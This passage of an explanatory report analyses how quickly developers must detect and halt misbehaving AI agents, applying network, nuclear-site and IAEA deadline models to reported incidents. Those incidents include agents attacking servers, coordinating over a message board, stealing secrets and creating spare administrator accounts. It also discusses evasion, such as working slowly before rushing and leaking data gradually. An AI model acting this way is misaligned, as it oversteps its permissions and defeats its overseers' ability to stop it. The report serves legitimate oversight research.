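It is unclear how much of that tendency came from training. OpenAI thinks that training probably made a message board a more obvious idea, and Willison suspects that the behaviour's origin in training is key to what went wrong. But the first agents to leave notes in May had no earlier board to learn from, so a capable model with an impossible task may come up with the idea on its own. METR also found that agents were often astonished by the July board, with one reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". This suggests that training had taught them a general habit of probing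 and cooperating rather than any memory of the earlier board. OpenAI could test this by training a second copy of the model with the server properly sealed and comparing the two on the same tasks, but it has not reported doing so.

Stopping the model took longer than stopping its runs. On 23 July, four days after the alert, staff reported that all work with this family of models had ended. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model and models developed from it. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) still in occasional use. A large developer saves many checkpoints, and researchers copy them for their own experiments. If the developer's list of checkpoints is incomplete, a shutdown based on it will miss some, just as an incomplete list of spare accounts leaves some active.

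In principle, a developer can undo learned behaviour by rolling back to a checkpoint from before the model learned it. That checkpoint must still exist, and the developer needs searchable training transcripts to find out when the behaviour began. The developer also has to repair the tasks and the scorer, because retraining under the same conditions would probably produce the same behaviour again. Finally, it has to trace any models derived from the affected one. These may include models that share none of its weights, since developers often train one model on the answers of another.

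It may be hard to tell which checkpoint to roll back to. According to a timeline that Willison quotes, OpenAI started a training run for an experimental model on 7 May. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to attack the package server. If that agent came from the same run, the model was already willing to attack its surroundings after a day, and a checkpoint from 7 May would lack the experience of the message board but might still have that willingness. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part in the July attack, and the agents of 19 July ran on yet another model, so rolling back one model would have left others that behave similarly.

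A developer can instead keep the model and try to correct it. After the contest episode, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access (OpenAI). Further training is cheaper than starting again from an old checkpoint, but the developer can confirm the improvement only in situations that its tests cover.

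Instructions can also suppress a behaviour without removing it. When OpenAI repeated its security tests with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. The weights were the same, so the tendency could return when someone runs the model without those additions, as researchers often do.

Every remedy open to a developer involves expensive delay. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards and its models' behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI reports significant cost and delays to its research but gives no figure. The expense gives a company racing to release models a reason to put off choosing a remedy, and each further day of training on the affected model adds to the training a rollback would discard.

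## How is a detection deadline calculated?

Real defenders don't know when an agent will take an irreversible step, so they can't find the detection deadline by subtraction, as was possible in the fictional timeline. They have to estimate how fast an agent could reach that step and decide how often being too late is acceptable. People who defend computer networks, guard nuclear plants and inspect nuclear material faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and each group has its own rule for setting a deadline.

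### Protection must outlast detection and reaction

The security writer Winn Schwartau set out the rule for networks in *Time-based security explained* (1998). A network is secure if P > D + R, where P is how long its protection holds up an attacker, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. Banks judge vaults the same way, by how long the metal resists a cutting torch.

Nobody can rate a computer network like a vault, because an unknown flaw may let an attacker in at once. Schwartau therefore sets P to zero. The exposure time is then D + R, and the company has to ask how much damage an intruder could do in that time. In Schwartau's example, software detects an attack in ten seconds, the alert takes two minutes to reach someone, and that person takes five minutes to get to a computer and two to fix the problem. The exposure is 9 minutes 10 seconds, and detection accounts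 for less than 2% of it. Schwartau adds that an alert sent at 5 p.m. on a Friday can take 64 hours to reach someone, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

The rule assumes that detection always works and that defenders know how long they take to detect and respond. Schwartau's example also leaves out insiders, and an AI agent working inside a company is more like an insider than a burglar.

Good figures for P are scarce. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for them in a public database of 5,856 breaches. Of the 1,795 cases that involved hacking or malicious software, 150 gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days. Only five gave an exact time until data left the network. Four of those five also gave an exact time to discovery, and in all four the data left before the breach was discovered. In one case, data left after two days and discovery took fifteen.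 Four cases are too few to establish a typical value, but they are no evidence that ordinary defences hold for longer than detection takes.

### The last useful alarm

Guards at a nuclear plant can estimate P better than a network's defenders can, because engineers can time how long a door or a fence holds. Much of the method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons lab. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes how to use a hand-held calculator to find the chance of responding in time. Mary Lynn Garcia, who used to work at Sandia, includes the method in a textbook on protecting sites. Its appendix *EASI Model* defines the result as the probability that guards receive the alarm while they still have time to respond.

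Garcia's chapter *Access Delay* points out that few sites can post a guard beside every valuable object. Barriers therefore have to hold an intruder until guards arrive, but they help only after somebody has noticed the intruder. Garcia told Purvis (2013) in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* that "delay without detection is not effective", and that a site whose police take 20 minutes to arrive needs more than 20 minutes of delay. An unwatched wall that takes an hour to break through gives the guards no extra time, because the hour has already passed when the alarm sounds.

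The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves enough time to respond. Workshop slides in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology* find it by working backwards from the escape. In their example, guards need 100 seconds to respond. The thief needs 60 seconds to free the material from its tie-downs, 10 to leave the building, 30 to reach the fence and 10 to climb it. An alarm as the thief starts to leave the building gives the guards only 50 seconds, but one as the thief starts on the tie-downs gives them 110, so the tie-downs are the critical detection point.

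In *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) judge a site by the chance of detecting an intruder before the critical detection point. They assume the intruder moves stealthily up to that point and then rushes, because alarms no longer matter. In *Physical Protection System Design*, Aragon (2013) adds that the defence must succeed on every path the intruder might take. Defenders therefore need to know those paths and the shortest time each takes. Whitehead and colleagues acknowledge that an insider complicates the calculation because an insider can start anywhere on the path. An AI agent with an administrator's credential may likewise start beyond the critical detection point.

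### How long it takes to make a bomb

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries don't secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The 2001 edition of the agency's glossary estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and bases its detection goals on these conversion times.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
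|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unused compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the country has already built every facility it needs, practised with dummy material and finished the rest of the bomb. An overseer of AI agents has reason to be similarly pessimistic. The agents of 19 July, for example, started with the signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

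Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the estimate for metal, since Los Alamos apparently made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a one-month detection goal would let a country finish the parts weeks before anyone notices. Cochran also argues that a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the country, and that 7 to 10 days would not even be enough for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the Security Council. In Schwartau's terms, the goals allow for detection time (D) but leave out reaction time (R). An AI developer would make the same mistake if it set its monitors a detection target equal to the agent's escape time, because that would leave no time to stop the agent.

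The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a given step on the path to a weapon. This definition fits AI agents well because different steps, such as creating a spare account and stealing a database, need different detection deadlines.

### From a race to a probability

Let *r* be the response time and *m* the average time an AI agent takes to reach a particular step. Making *r* shorter than *m* isn't enough, because an agent that takes half an hour on average will sometimes take two minutes. The simplest model treats the waiting time as exponential, which means the agent is equally likely to take the step in any given second, however long it has been misbehaving.

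The chance of losing the race follows from dividing *r* into many short slices of length *s*. The agent takes the step within one slice with a probability of about *s/m*, so it gets through the slice without taking it with probability 1 − *s/m*. The halt comes first only if this happens in all *r/s* slices, which has probability (1 − *s/m*) to the power *r/s*. As the slices get shorter, that approaches exp(−*r/m*), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The step therefore comes before the halt with probability

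1 − exp(−*r/m*).

If *n* agents start misbehaving at the same time, work independently, and need only one success between them, the company must stop them all before any succeeds. The probability of this is exp(−*r/m*) raised to the power *n*, or exp(−*nr/m*), which is the same as for one agent whose average time is *m/n*.

A company can also start from the risk it will accept. To keep the chance of losing at *q*, it needs a response time of at most

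*r* = −(*m/n*) × ln(1 − *q*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small risks this is roughly *q* × *m/n*. A company that accepts a 5% risk thus has to halt a single agent within about a twentieth of the agent's average time to the step.

Some monitoring takes place only at intervals. If a review every *H* minutes instantly halts any misbehaving agent, an agent that starts at a random moment has between zero and *H* minutes before the next review, with every value equally likely. Averaging the probability of losing over those values gives

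1 − (*m/H*) × (1 − exp(−*H/m*)).

### The example of 29 minutes

The numbers below illustrate the formulas and don't predict any real agent's behaviour. Here *m* is 29 minutes, the average time criminals take to reach a second machine, according to CrowdStrike. Using this figure treats that move as if it were irreversible.

| Response time | Chance that one agent takes the step first | Chance that at least one of ten does |
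|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 10 minutes | 29% | 97% |
| 95 seconds | 5% | 42% |
| 9 seconds | 0.5% | 5% |

To keep the risk to 5%, a company must respond within about 89 seconds for one agent and 9 seconds for ten. That time has to cover detecting the misbehaviour, deciding that it is real and stopping the agent. If stopping an agent takes 40 seconds, the company has about 49 seconds for the first two steps when it faces a single agent, which is too little for a person to read much of a transcript. With ten agents, the risk would exceed 5% even if the alarm were instant.

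If the company reviewed hourly and could halt the agent instantly, a single misbehaving agent would entrench itself before being stopped 58% of the time. With daily reviews, that would rise to 98%. The company would have to review every three minutes to bring the risk down to 5%. If it reviewed hourly but then needed another hour to stop the agent, the risk would be about 95%.

A median response time can fail to reflect most of the risk. Suppose a company halts an agent in 95 seconds nine times out of ten, but the tenth alarm waits until the end of a weekend. The median response is 95 seconds, yet the agent has about a 15% chance of entrenching itself before the company halts it, and ten percentage points of that come from the delayed alarm. Having someone on duty at weekends would reduce the risk more than cutting the usual response from 95 to 50 seconds.

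### Steps that come in sequence

Under the exponential model, the first second is as dangerous as any other. This may be realistic for an agent that already has the rights it needs and only has to use them. But an agent that must first find a flaw, then a credential, then a route to the data can't finish in the first second, even if it takes the same time on average.

Suppose the agent has to complete *k* stages in order, each with an exponential time that averages *m/k*, so that the whole path still averages *m*. With *x* = *kr/m*, the chance that the agent finishes before the halt is one minus exp(−*x*) times the sum of the first *k* terms of the series 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 and so on. For an average of 29 minutes, this gives:

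| Stages | A 60-minute response loses | A 95-second response loses | Response needed for 5% risk, one agent | Response needed for 5% risk, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 5% | 89 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 92% | 0.6% | 5 minutes | 91 seconds |
| 4 | 96% | Under 0.01% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

With four stages instead of one, the company has about seven times as long to stop one agent and over thirty times as long to stop ten. The 9-second figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that an agent can succeed at any moment. But a company that takes 60 minutes to respond fails more often as stages are added, because the agent's time varies less around the average and the long delays the company relied on become rarer.

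CrowdStrike's fastest recorded breakout, at 27 seconds, offers a rough check on the exponential model. Under that model, the fastest of *N* breakouts takes 29/*N* minutes on average, so one would expect a 27-second record from about 64 intrusions. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many intrusions it timed, but if it timed several hundred, the fastest should have been much shorter than 27 seconds under the model. That would suggest that real intruders have to get through several stages or need some minimum time.

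The July agents seem to fit both models at different times, because they were slow to find new ways in but quick to use a valuable credential once they had one. A developer could therefore use the sequential model while an agent is still confined and the exponential model once it holds an administrator's key.

### Agents that share obstacles, and agents that wait

Ten copies of one model tend to try the same ideas and fail at the same obstacles, so their successes aren't independent. When they behave this way, the company faces something closer to one agent than to ten. If each agent alone would beat a 95-second response 5.3% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten does so is between 5.3%, if they all succeed or fail together, and 53%, if no two ever succeed on the same occasion. If the agents were independent, the chance would be 42%, near the top of this range.

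These limits hold only if the agents don't speed one another up. In July they used the message board to do so. Applying the formula to the roughly 700 agents in the attack gives a deadline of about an eighth of a second, which is too short to be a useful target. In such cases it makes more sense to treat the group as a single fast agent and estimate its pace from what past groups have done.

Shared weaknesses can also make rare failures larger. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two US Federal Reserve economists, models a fleet of agents built on the same underlying model. Adding agents does not average out the risk that they all fail together, and the paper derives a similar limit for detection. Its numbers are illustrative, but its argument gives reason not to rely on a low average failure rate. If a fleet behaves well for 99 days and every agent misbehaves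 on the hundredth, its operators need a way to halt all the agents at once.

An agent that wants to stay hidden may work slowly, which raises *m* but may also raise the detection time by the same factor. If an agent works ten times more slowly and the company takes ten times as long to notice it, the effect on risk depends on what makes up the response time. The ratio *r/m* and the risk hardly change if detection takes up nearly all of that time, but both fall if judgement and stopping take up most of it. A careful agent could also proceed quietly until no alarm can come in time and then rush, as Sandia's imagined intruder does, so the company can't safely estimate the agent's final speed from its early pace.

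Nuclear inspectors use different checks to catch fast and slow diversions of material. The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt if a country takes enough material for a bomb in a short time, and protracted if it takes a little at a time. Inspectors look for abrupt diversions through frequent inspections, and they can detect protracted ones by periodically accounting for all the material. An AI developer could similarly detect a slow leak by adding up all the data that an agent and its successors send out over a month, even if no single transfer is large enough to raise an alarm.

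### Several chances to raise the alarm

So far the response time has included a fixed delay for detection, but a monitor may miss one step and notice the next. Path analysis for nuclear plants allows for this by giving each of an intruder's steps its own chance of detection and counting only those that leave enough time to respond.

In the fictional timeline, the agent takes suspicious steps at 09:00, 09:06, 09:14, 09:20 and 09:28 before the private file leaves at 09:45. If the monitor has a 30% chance of detecting each step as it happens, independently of the others, the chance of an alarm in time is 1 − 0.7^k, where k is the number of steps before the deadline.

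| Time from alarm to halt | Detection deadline | Steps that count | Chance of saving the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 08:55 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 minutes | 09:05 | 1 | 30% |
| 30 minutes | 09:15 | 3 | 66% |
| 20 minutes | 09:25 | 4 | 76% |
| 10 minutes | 09:35 | 5 | 83% |

Because the agent needs several steps, a company that can halt it in 20 minutes can miss the first three and still save the file. A faster halt can also help more than a better monitor. If a company that takes 40 minutes doubled its monitor's accuracy to 60%, it would save the file 60% of the time. If it instead kept the accuracy at 30% and cut the halt time to 20 minutes, it would save the file 76% of the time.

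The calculation is too optimistic if the chances to catch the agent aren't independent. A monitor that can't distinguish an agent using a stolen password from a legitimate user may miss every step the agent takes with that password, so four chances are effectively one. Using different kinds of monitor helps, such as one that reads the agent's reasoning and one that watches network traffic.

The chance of detection should also count only alarms raised in response to the misbehaviour itself. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents 9,429 artificial records of coding agents at work. Some of the agents go rogue in ways modelled on real incidents, and the records mark the first rogue step in each of those runs. One tested monitor, with 847 fixed rules, flagged 86% of the rogue runs. But only 23% of those alarms came at the first rogue step or within three steps after it,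 no better than random timing, and most of the others came while the agent was still behaving properly. So only about 20% of rogue runs (23% of 86%) had an alarm that was both justified and early. A company that used 86% in the chain calculation would badly overestimate its safety. An alarm before the misbehaviour could still lead someone to stop the agent, but a company that acted on such alarms would also stop many honest agents.

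### Buying time

A company can also slow the agent down, but the delay helps only if it comes after detection. In another of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's examples, armed thieves need 155 seconds to get in and out of a site, and guards need 140 seconds to reach them. The thieves cross the fence by ladder without touching its sensor, so the first likely alarm comes at the building's door. By then the thieves need only 100 more seconds, and the guards arrive too late.

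The proposed improvements are cameras, a second hardened door and restraints on the containers. They add 85 seconds to the theft, but only the 60 seconds added by the restraints come after the thieves have entered the building. This raises the time remaining at that point to 160 seconds, which is enough for the guards to respond even though they are no faster. The cameras also let staff confirm quickly that the alarm is real. Together, the improvements raise the overall rating from "very low" to "very high".

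Like the restraints, a limit on outgoing data would set a minimum time that the agent can't beat, however fast it thinks. Copying a terabyte out of a network takes about 2 hours 47 minutes at 100 megabytes a second and about 28 hours at 10. The limit has to apply to all agents together, because if ten agents each have their own allowance, the copy takes a tenth of the time. A company can also hold each deletion of a backup for a day, but the delay helps only if the request itself alerts somebody.

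Pausing an agent automatically can give people time to interpret an alarm without missing the deadline. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends immediately restricting a suspicious agent by pausing its tools or letting it only simulate actions, requiring human approval, revoking its credentials and limiting its outgoing traffic. The session stays intact for investigators. In the fictional timeline, a pause at 09:30 would have kept the file private even if the engineer had taken until lunchtime to decide what the alarm meant.

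False alarms would needlessly pause some honest runs. The IAEA usually sets the probability of a false alarm in its material accounts at 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. At a 5% rate, a developer with 10,000 honest runs a day would pause 500 of them. The developer could probably tolerate this if the agents resumed where they had stopped, but probably not if each pause destroyed days of work.

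Narrow permissions allow more time for detection because they give the agent more stages to get through. If one credential opens everything and the agent takes 29 minutes on average to use it, the agent must be detected within 89 seconds to keep the risk that it succeeds first to 5%. If it also has to get through a second stage that takes just as long on average, the deadline extends to about ten minutes. Developers can also remove some permissions altogether. Garcia advises shops that can't delay a burglar for long enough to leave no money in the till overnight. Similarly, a developer can keep model weights off any machine that agents can reach. Nagaraj and Lee find that removing a dangerous ability keeps working as agents become more capable, whereas detection has to improve continually to keep up.

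Requiring a second person can also block a step that one insider could take alone. In another of Oak Ridge's examples, a worker steals material during a break and carries it out with a routine sample. Time hardly matters because the worker can wait for a good moment. The main remedy is a rule that nobody enters the storeroom alone, which raises the chance of detection at the container from "very low" to "very high".

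Short-lived credentials limit what an agent can do even if nobody detects its misbehavior, because they stop working when they expire. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists them, along with strict isolation of tests, among the controls that the Hugging Face incident supports. If an agent steals a credential at a random point in its *H*-minute life, the time until it expires is random in the same way as the time until the next periodic review, so the same formula applies. If the agent takes an average of 29 minutes to make harmful use of the credential, a one-hour credential expires too late 58% of the time, and a three-minute credential expires too late 5% of the time. The year-long tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained on 9 July gave almost no protection of this kind.

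Credential expiry doesn't stop an agent that can renew its credential or that uses the first minutes to create a permanent account. Farhang and Grossklags study a more general version of expiry, in which the defender resets the whole system to a safe state on a schedule. Each reset has a downside for the defender, so they calculate how often resetting is worthwhile.

### Deadlines for different steps

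How late an alarm can come depends on how fast the agent can take a step and how hard it is to undo.

| Kind of step | Examples | Latest useful alarm | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible and quick | Publishing a private file; deleting the last backup | Before the step | Blocking review |
| Irreversible but slow | Copying a very large file through a limited connection | Minimum duration of the step, less the time to halt it | Limit on outgoing data, with an automatic pause |
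| Costly to undo | Administrator control of a cluster; a poisoned software cache | Minutes | Live monitoring, with an automatic pause |
| Cheap to undo | An ordinary spare account; one stolen credential with few rights | Hours or days | Regular review and expiry |

If an irreversible step takes one second, even an excellent monitor has no time to react. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion in their model, where no amount of monitoring lowers the chance of an eventual irreversible disaster and only prevention does. They assume that no review can intercept the action. That assumption is false for a blocking review, which holds the upload or deletion until the check has finished. The check then slows the company somewhat, but it no longer gives the agent extra time to act undetected.

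For example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the objection that an agent's harmful code could reach a product before anyone takes down the agent. It proposes reviewing the code before merging it. Staff will discover some problems only after a merge, so they must also be able to trace everything the agent has contributed since the last clean version, pull it from every product and check it again. This quarantine works only for code the company still controls.

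Reviewing every action this way would slow agents down, and reviewers who see thousands of harmless requests may start approving them without reading them. In most jobs, an agent can take only a few irreversible steps, so a company can block just those.

For steps that are costly to undo, the case for a deadline of minutes is based on how quickly agents have used powerful access. They did so within 22 minutes in the case of the spare administrator accounts at OpenAI in June, and within six minutes in the database theft of May 2026. Even a response within five or ten minutes would sometimes come too late. The company would then have to rebuild some machines, which is expensive but leaves it no worse off in the long run, so it can reasonably accept a higher risk of responding too late than it would for a leak.

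If a step is easy to undo, the company doesn't need to catch the agent before it acts, because it can reverse the step afterwards. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents caused by an agent and repairs them automatically. Its checks took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work. Such repairs have to happen before the logs expire.

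A deadline of hours or days is safe only if a step that is easy to undo doesn't lead quickly to one that is hard to undo. If a spare account can publish private files without review, the agent may publish the first file a minute after creating the account. The deadline for detecting the account must then be as short as the one for detecting the publication. On 26 June, the accounts that OpenAI's agents created had administrator rights on a server that many other machines relied on for software, so a daily check for new accounts would have been too slow. A daily check might have been enough if changes to that software had been blocked until reviewed and the server had had no route to anything irreplaceable.

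## How fast do AI developers detect and stop their own agents today?

OpenAI appears to be the only large AI developer that has published times for detecting and stopping its own agents. Since August 2026, it has aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behavior, and to pause the agents if staff can't rule out a serious violation within the next 30 minutes. A pause that fast on 19 July would have come before the agents read 956 secrets. But an agent with administrator rights can create a spare account in less than an hour, and in September OpenAI took more than two and a half hours to stop a misbehaving run.

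### Two half-hours

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They read the numbers the model computes rather than the words it writes. This helps because a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

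When a detector flags something, the system escalates the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage. They examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. By late October there were four automated layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): the detectors, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates further, and a fuller automated investigation. People then respond.

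OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags an agent's activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Both half-hours are targets, and the first starts when the activity surfaces, which can be long after it begins. If an agent starts misbehaving at 09:00 and no detector reacts until 11:00, an alert at 11:30 and a pause at 12:00 would meet both targets, even though the pause would come three hours after the misbehavior began. OpenAI can therefore meet its targets every time and still miss most detection deadlines. The second target applies only to the most serious alerts, and the August announcement sets no time for pausing after the others.

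Arguably the more important change is that, under the August rule, staff must pause agents if they are still unsure after half an hour. In July, agents kept running while staff investigated. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. It gives less protection when staff are confident but wrong, as the on-call team was on 27 June. It would also have been too slow on 26 June, when agents had two spare accounts within 22 minutes of first getting administrator rights.

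### Wider coverage at a fifth of the compute

AiNews reported that, earlier in 2026, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 was already flagging misbehaviour by OpenAI's internal coding agents within 30 minutes and had reviewed tens of millions of their runs. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on its largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, and agents taking a security test turned out to be dangerous too.

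OpenAI also says that the guardrails around its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, applying those guardrails more widely would have helped more than building a better detector.

The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a stronger model, might have critical hacking abilities, and extended monitoring to everything Astra does with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

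Monitoring OpenAI's agents takes extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, which is the computing used to run models rather than train them. The share varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the proportion of its total computing that it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much monitoring adds to that total.

A fifth is a lot for a company that is short of computing power, so developers have a reason not to monitor work that seems harmless. The layered design uses less computing power because only the lightweight detectors run on everything. If they miss an agent, the investigators, which need more computing power, may never examine it. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

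### The 35-second halt

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI no longer relies on a model's good behaviour. It trains its leading models without a live internet connection, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the gaps. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job, a step that still depended on people in August.

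OpenAI stops models through *Control Room*, a central system announced on 9 November. It connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into the experiment. If Control Room fails, the models stop too.

The remaining delay occurs because the servers briefly store the result of checking whether a job has permission to run, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news account of the changes. A stop order takes effect only after the stored result expires. OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero.

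A central switch is valuable because research jobs can involve thousands of agents. OpenAI mentions 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If staff had to stop them one at a time, most would keep running for hours.

But the 35 seconds cover only the last step, which starts after the monitor has flagged the agent, investigators have escalated the case, and a person or an automatic rule has triggered the stop. Suppose those earlier steps take an hour and the agent, as in the earlier illustration, takes 29 minutes on average to reach an irreversible step. Cutting the last step from 35 seconds to zero would then lower the chance of being too late only from 87.6% to 87.4%.

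In a training run from 20 September, an agent gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, linked in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. The whole response took up to 2 hours 48 minutes, and a 35-second halt would be about a third of one percent of that time.

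Detection was fast, and so was the first human reaction, even though 20 September was a Sunday. Nearly all the delay came between the start of the review and the halt. If the August rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run after about 45 minutes, about two hours earlier than they did. They may have considered it less serious at first. OpenAI later took it seriously enough to stop training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and it added two independent layers of blocking to the network.

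Halting a model's output also doesn't stop programs that an agent has already installed, such as the script from the Hugging Face incident. And OpenAI's published halt time of 35 seconds is for research jobs, so it doesn't clearly apply to the agents its employees use in their daily work. Those agents can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which is more valuable access than most research models have. OpenAI calls the start of daily use by employees a major change in risk. It monitors all such use of its leading models and pays particular attention to data leaving the company.

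### Anthropic's monitors and METR's review

Anthropic does not appear to have published target times for raising an alert, reviewing it or halting a run. The closest figure to a detection time is David Rein's estimate of days or at most weeks, from the exercise inside the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes which safeguards the company uses and separates after-the-fact monitoring from blocking interventions. The latter include protection of model weights, sandboxes, review of code before staff merge it, and classifiers that can stop an internal agent's action. Anthropic also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, as a company setting deadlines would need to. For both kinds of threat, it considers its safeguards likely to prevent catastrophic harm from internal use if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts. If a model has hidden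 misalignment in every context, Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely".

Anthropic's monitoring has also had gaps. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case the company disclosed in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, so even good detectors could not have shortened the response time.

Anthropic found the January 2026 break-in only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A simple scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, so the search took weeks at most.

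In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were solid and that, as long as they held, it did not need to slow down or pause its most capable models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the underlying claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training.

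This supports Anthropic's conclusion more than its reasoning. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, that reassurance will weaken as they improve, and monitoring has to be ready before it no longer holds. METR considered the evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

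Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't time any alarms or watch anyone respond to one. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. METR expects different terms for future reviews, which could let its staff measure response times directly.

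### Google DeepMind and Meta

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have published how long it takes to detect or stop its own agents. Both took part in METR's assessment in the spring. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary of METR's assessment, lists a catch rate above 80% for monitors in artificial scenarios but no response times, so it doesn't show whether the alarms would come in time.

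The lack of published times doesn't show that either company is slow, because both may have strict internal targets. OpenAI published its own targets only after its agents had broken into another company. Still, outsiders can't hold a developer to a time it hasn't announced, and they can't tell whether it has a fast system or no system at all.

### Blocking review and after-the-fact monitoring

OpenAI combines both approaches for Codex, its coding agent. It generally requires employees to use Auto-Review, which assesses an agent's potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. It also monitors each run as a whole. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors missed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, but its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

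A blocking review stops any action it catches before that action takes effect, whereas after-the-fact monitoring may take seconds or months to catch it, depending on when a person or program reads the record. But a check on a single action can easily miss harm that builds up gradually, which a monitor that reads the whole run can detect.

OpenAI tested a monitor of this kind by replaying situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses deserves a harsher rating. After noticing that a resource had disappeared, the model logged in to other live machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to enter other employees' machines, all without good reason. A company that wants early warning of entrenchment should be alerted to such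 lateral movement even when it causes no damage.

After-the-fact monitoring uses computing power but doesn't make an honest agent wait. Blocking review delays each action it checks, and the length of the delay depends mostly on whether a person or a program does the checking. As an invented example, if an agent acts every ten seconds, a two-second automatic check on every action would make its work take 20% longer, while a five-minute human review of each one would make it take 31 times as long. If only one action in a hundred needed approval, the automatic check would add 0.2% and the human review 30%.

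These figures support blocking only irreversible actions, but they apply only when the reviewer is at work. An agent that needs approval at midnight may have to wait until morning. That delay is safe, but it gives users a reason to ask for broader permissions for the agent.

After public release, OpenAI relies more on investigating incidents once they have happened. It still blocks some dangerous requests, but investigators can connect suspicious activity across several accounts, which a check on a single request can't do. Some harm will have happened before they make the connection.

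### Who may stop a run at night

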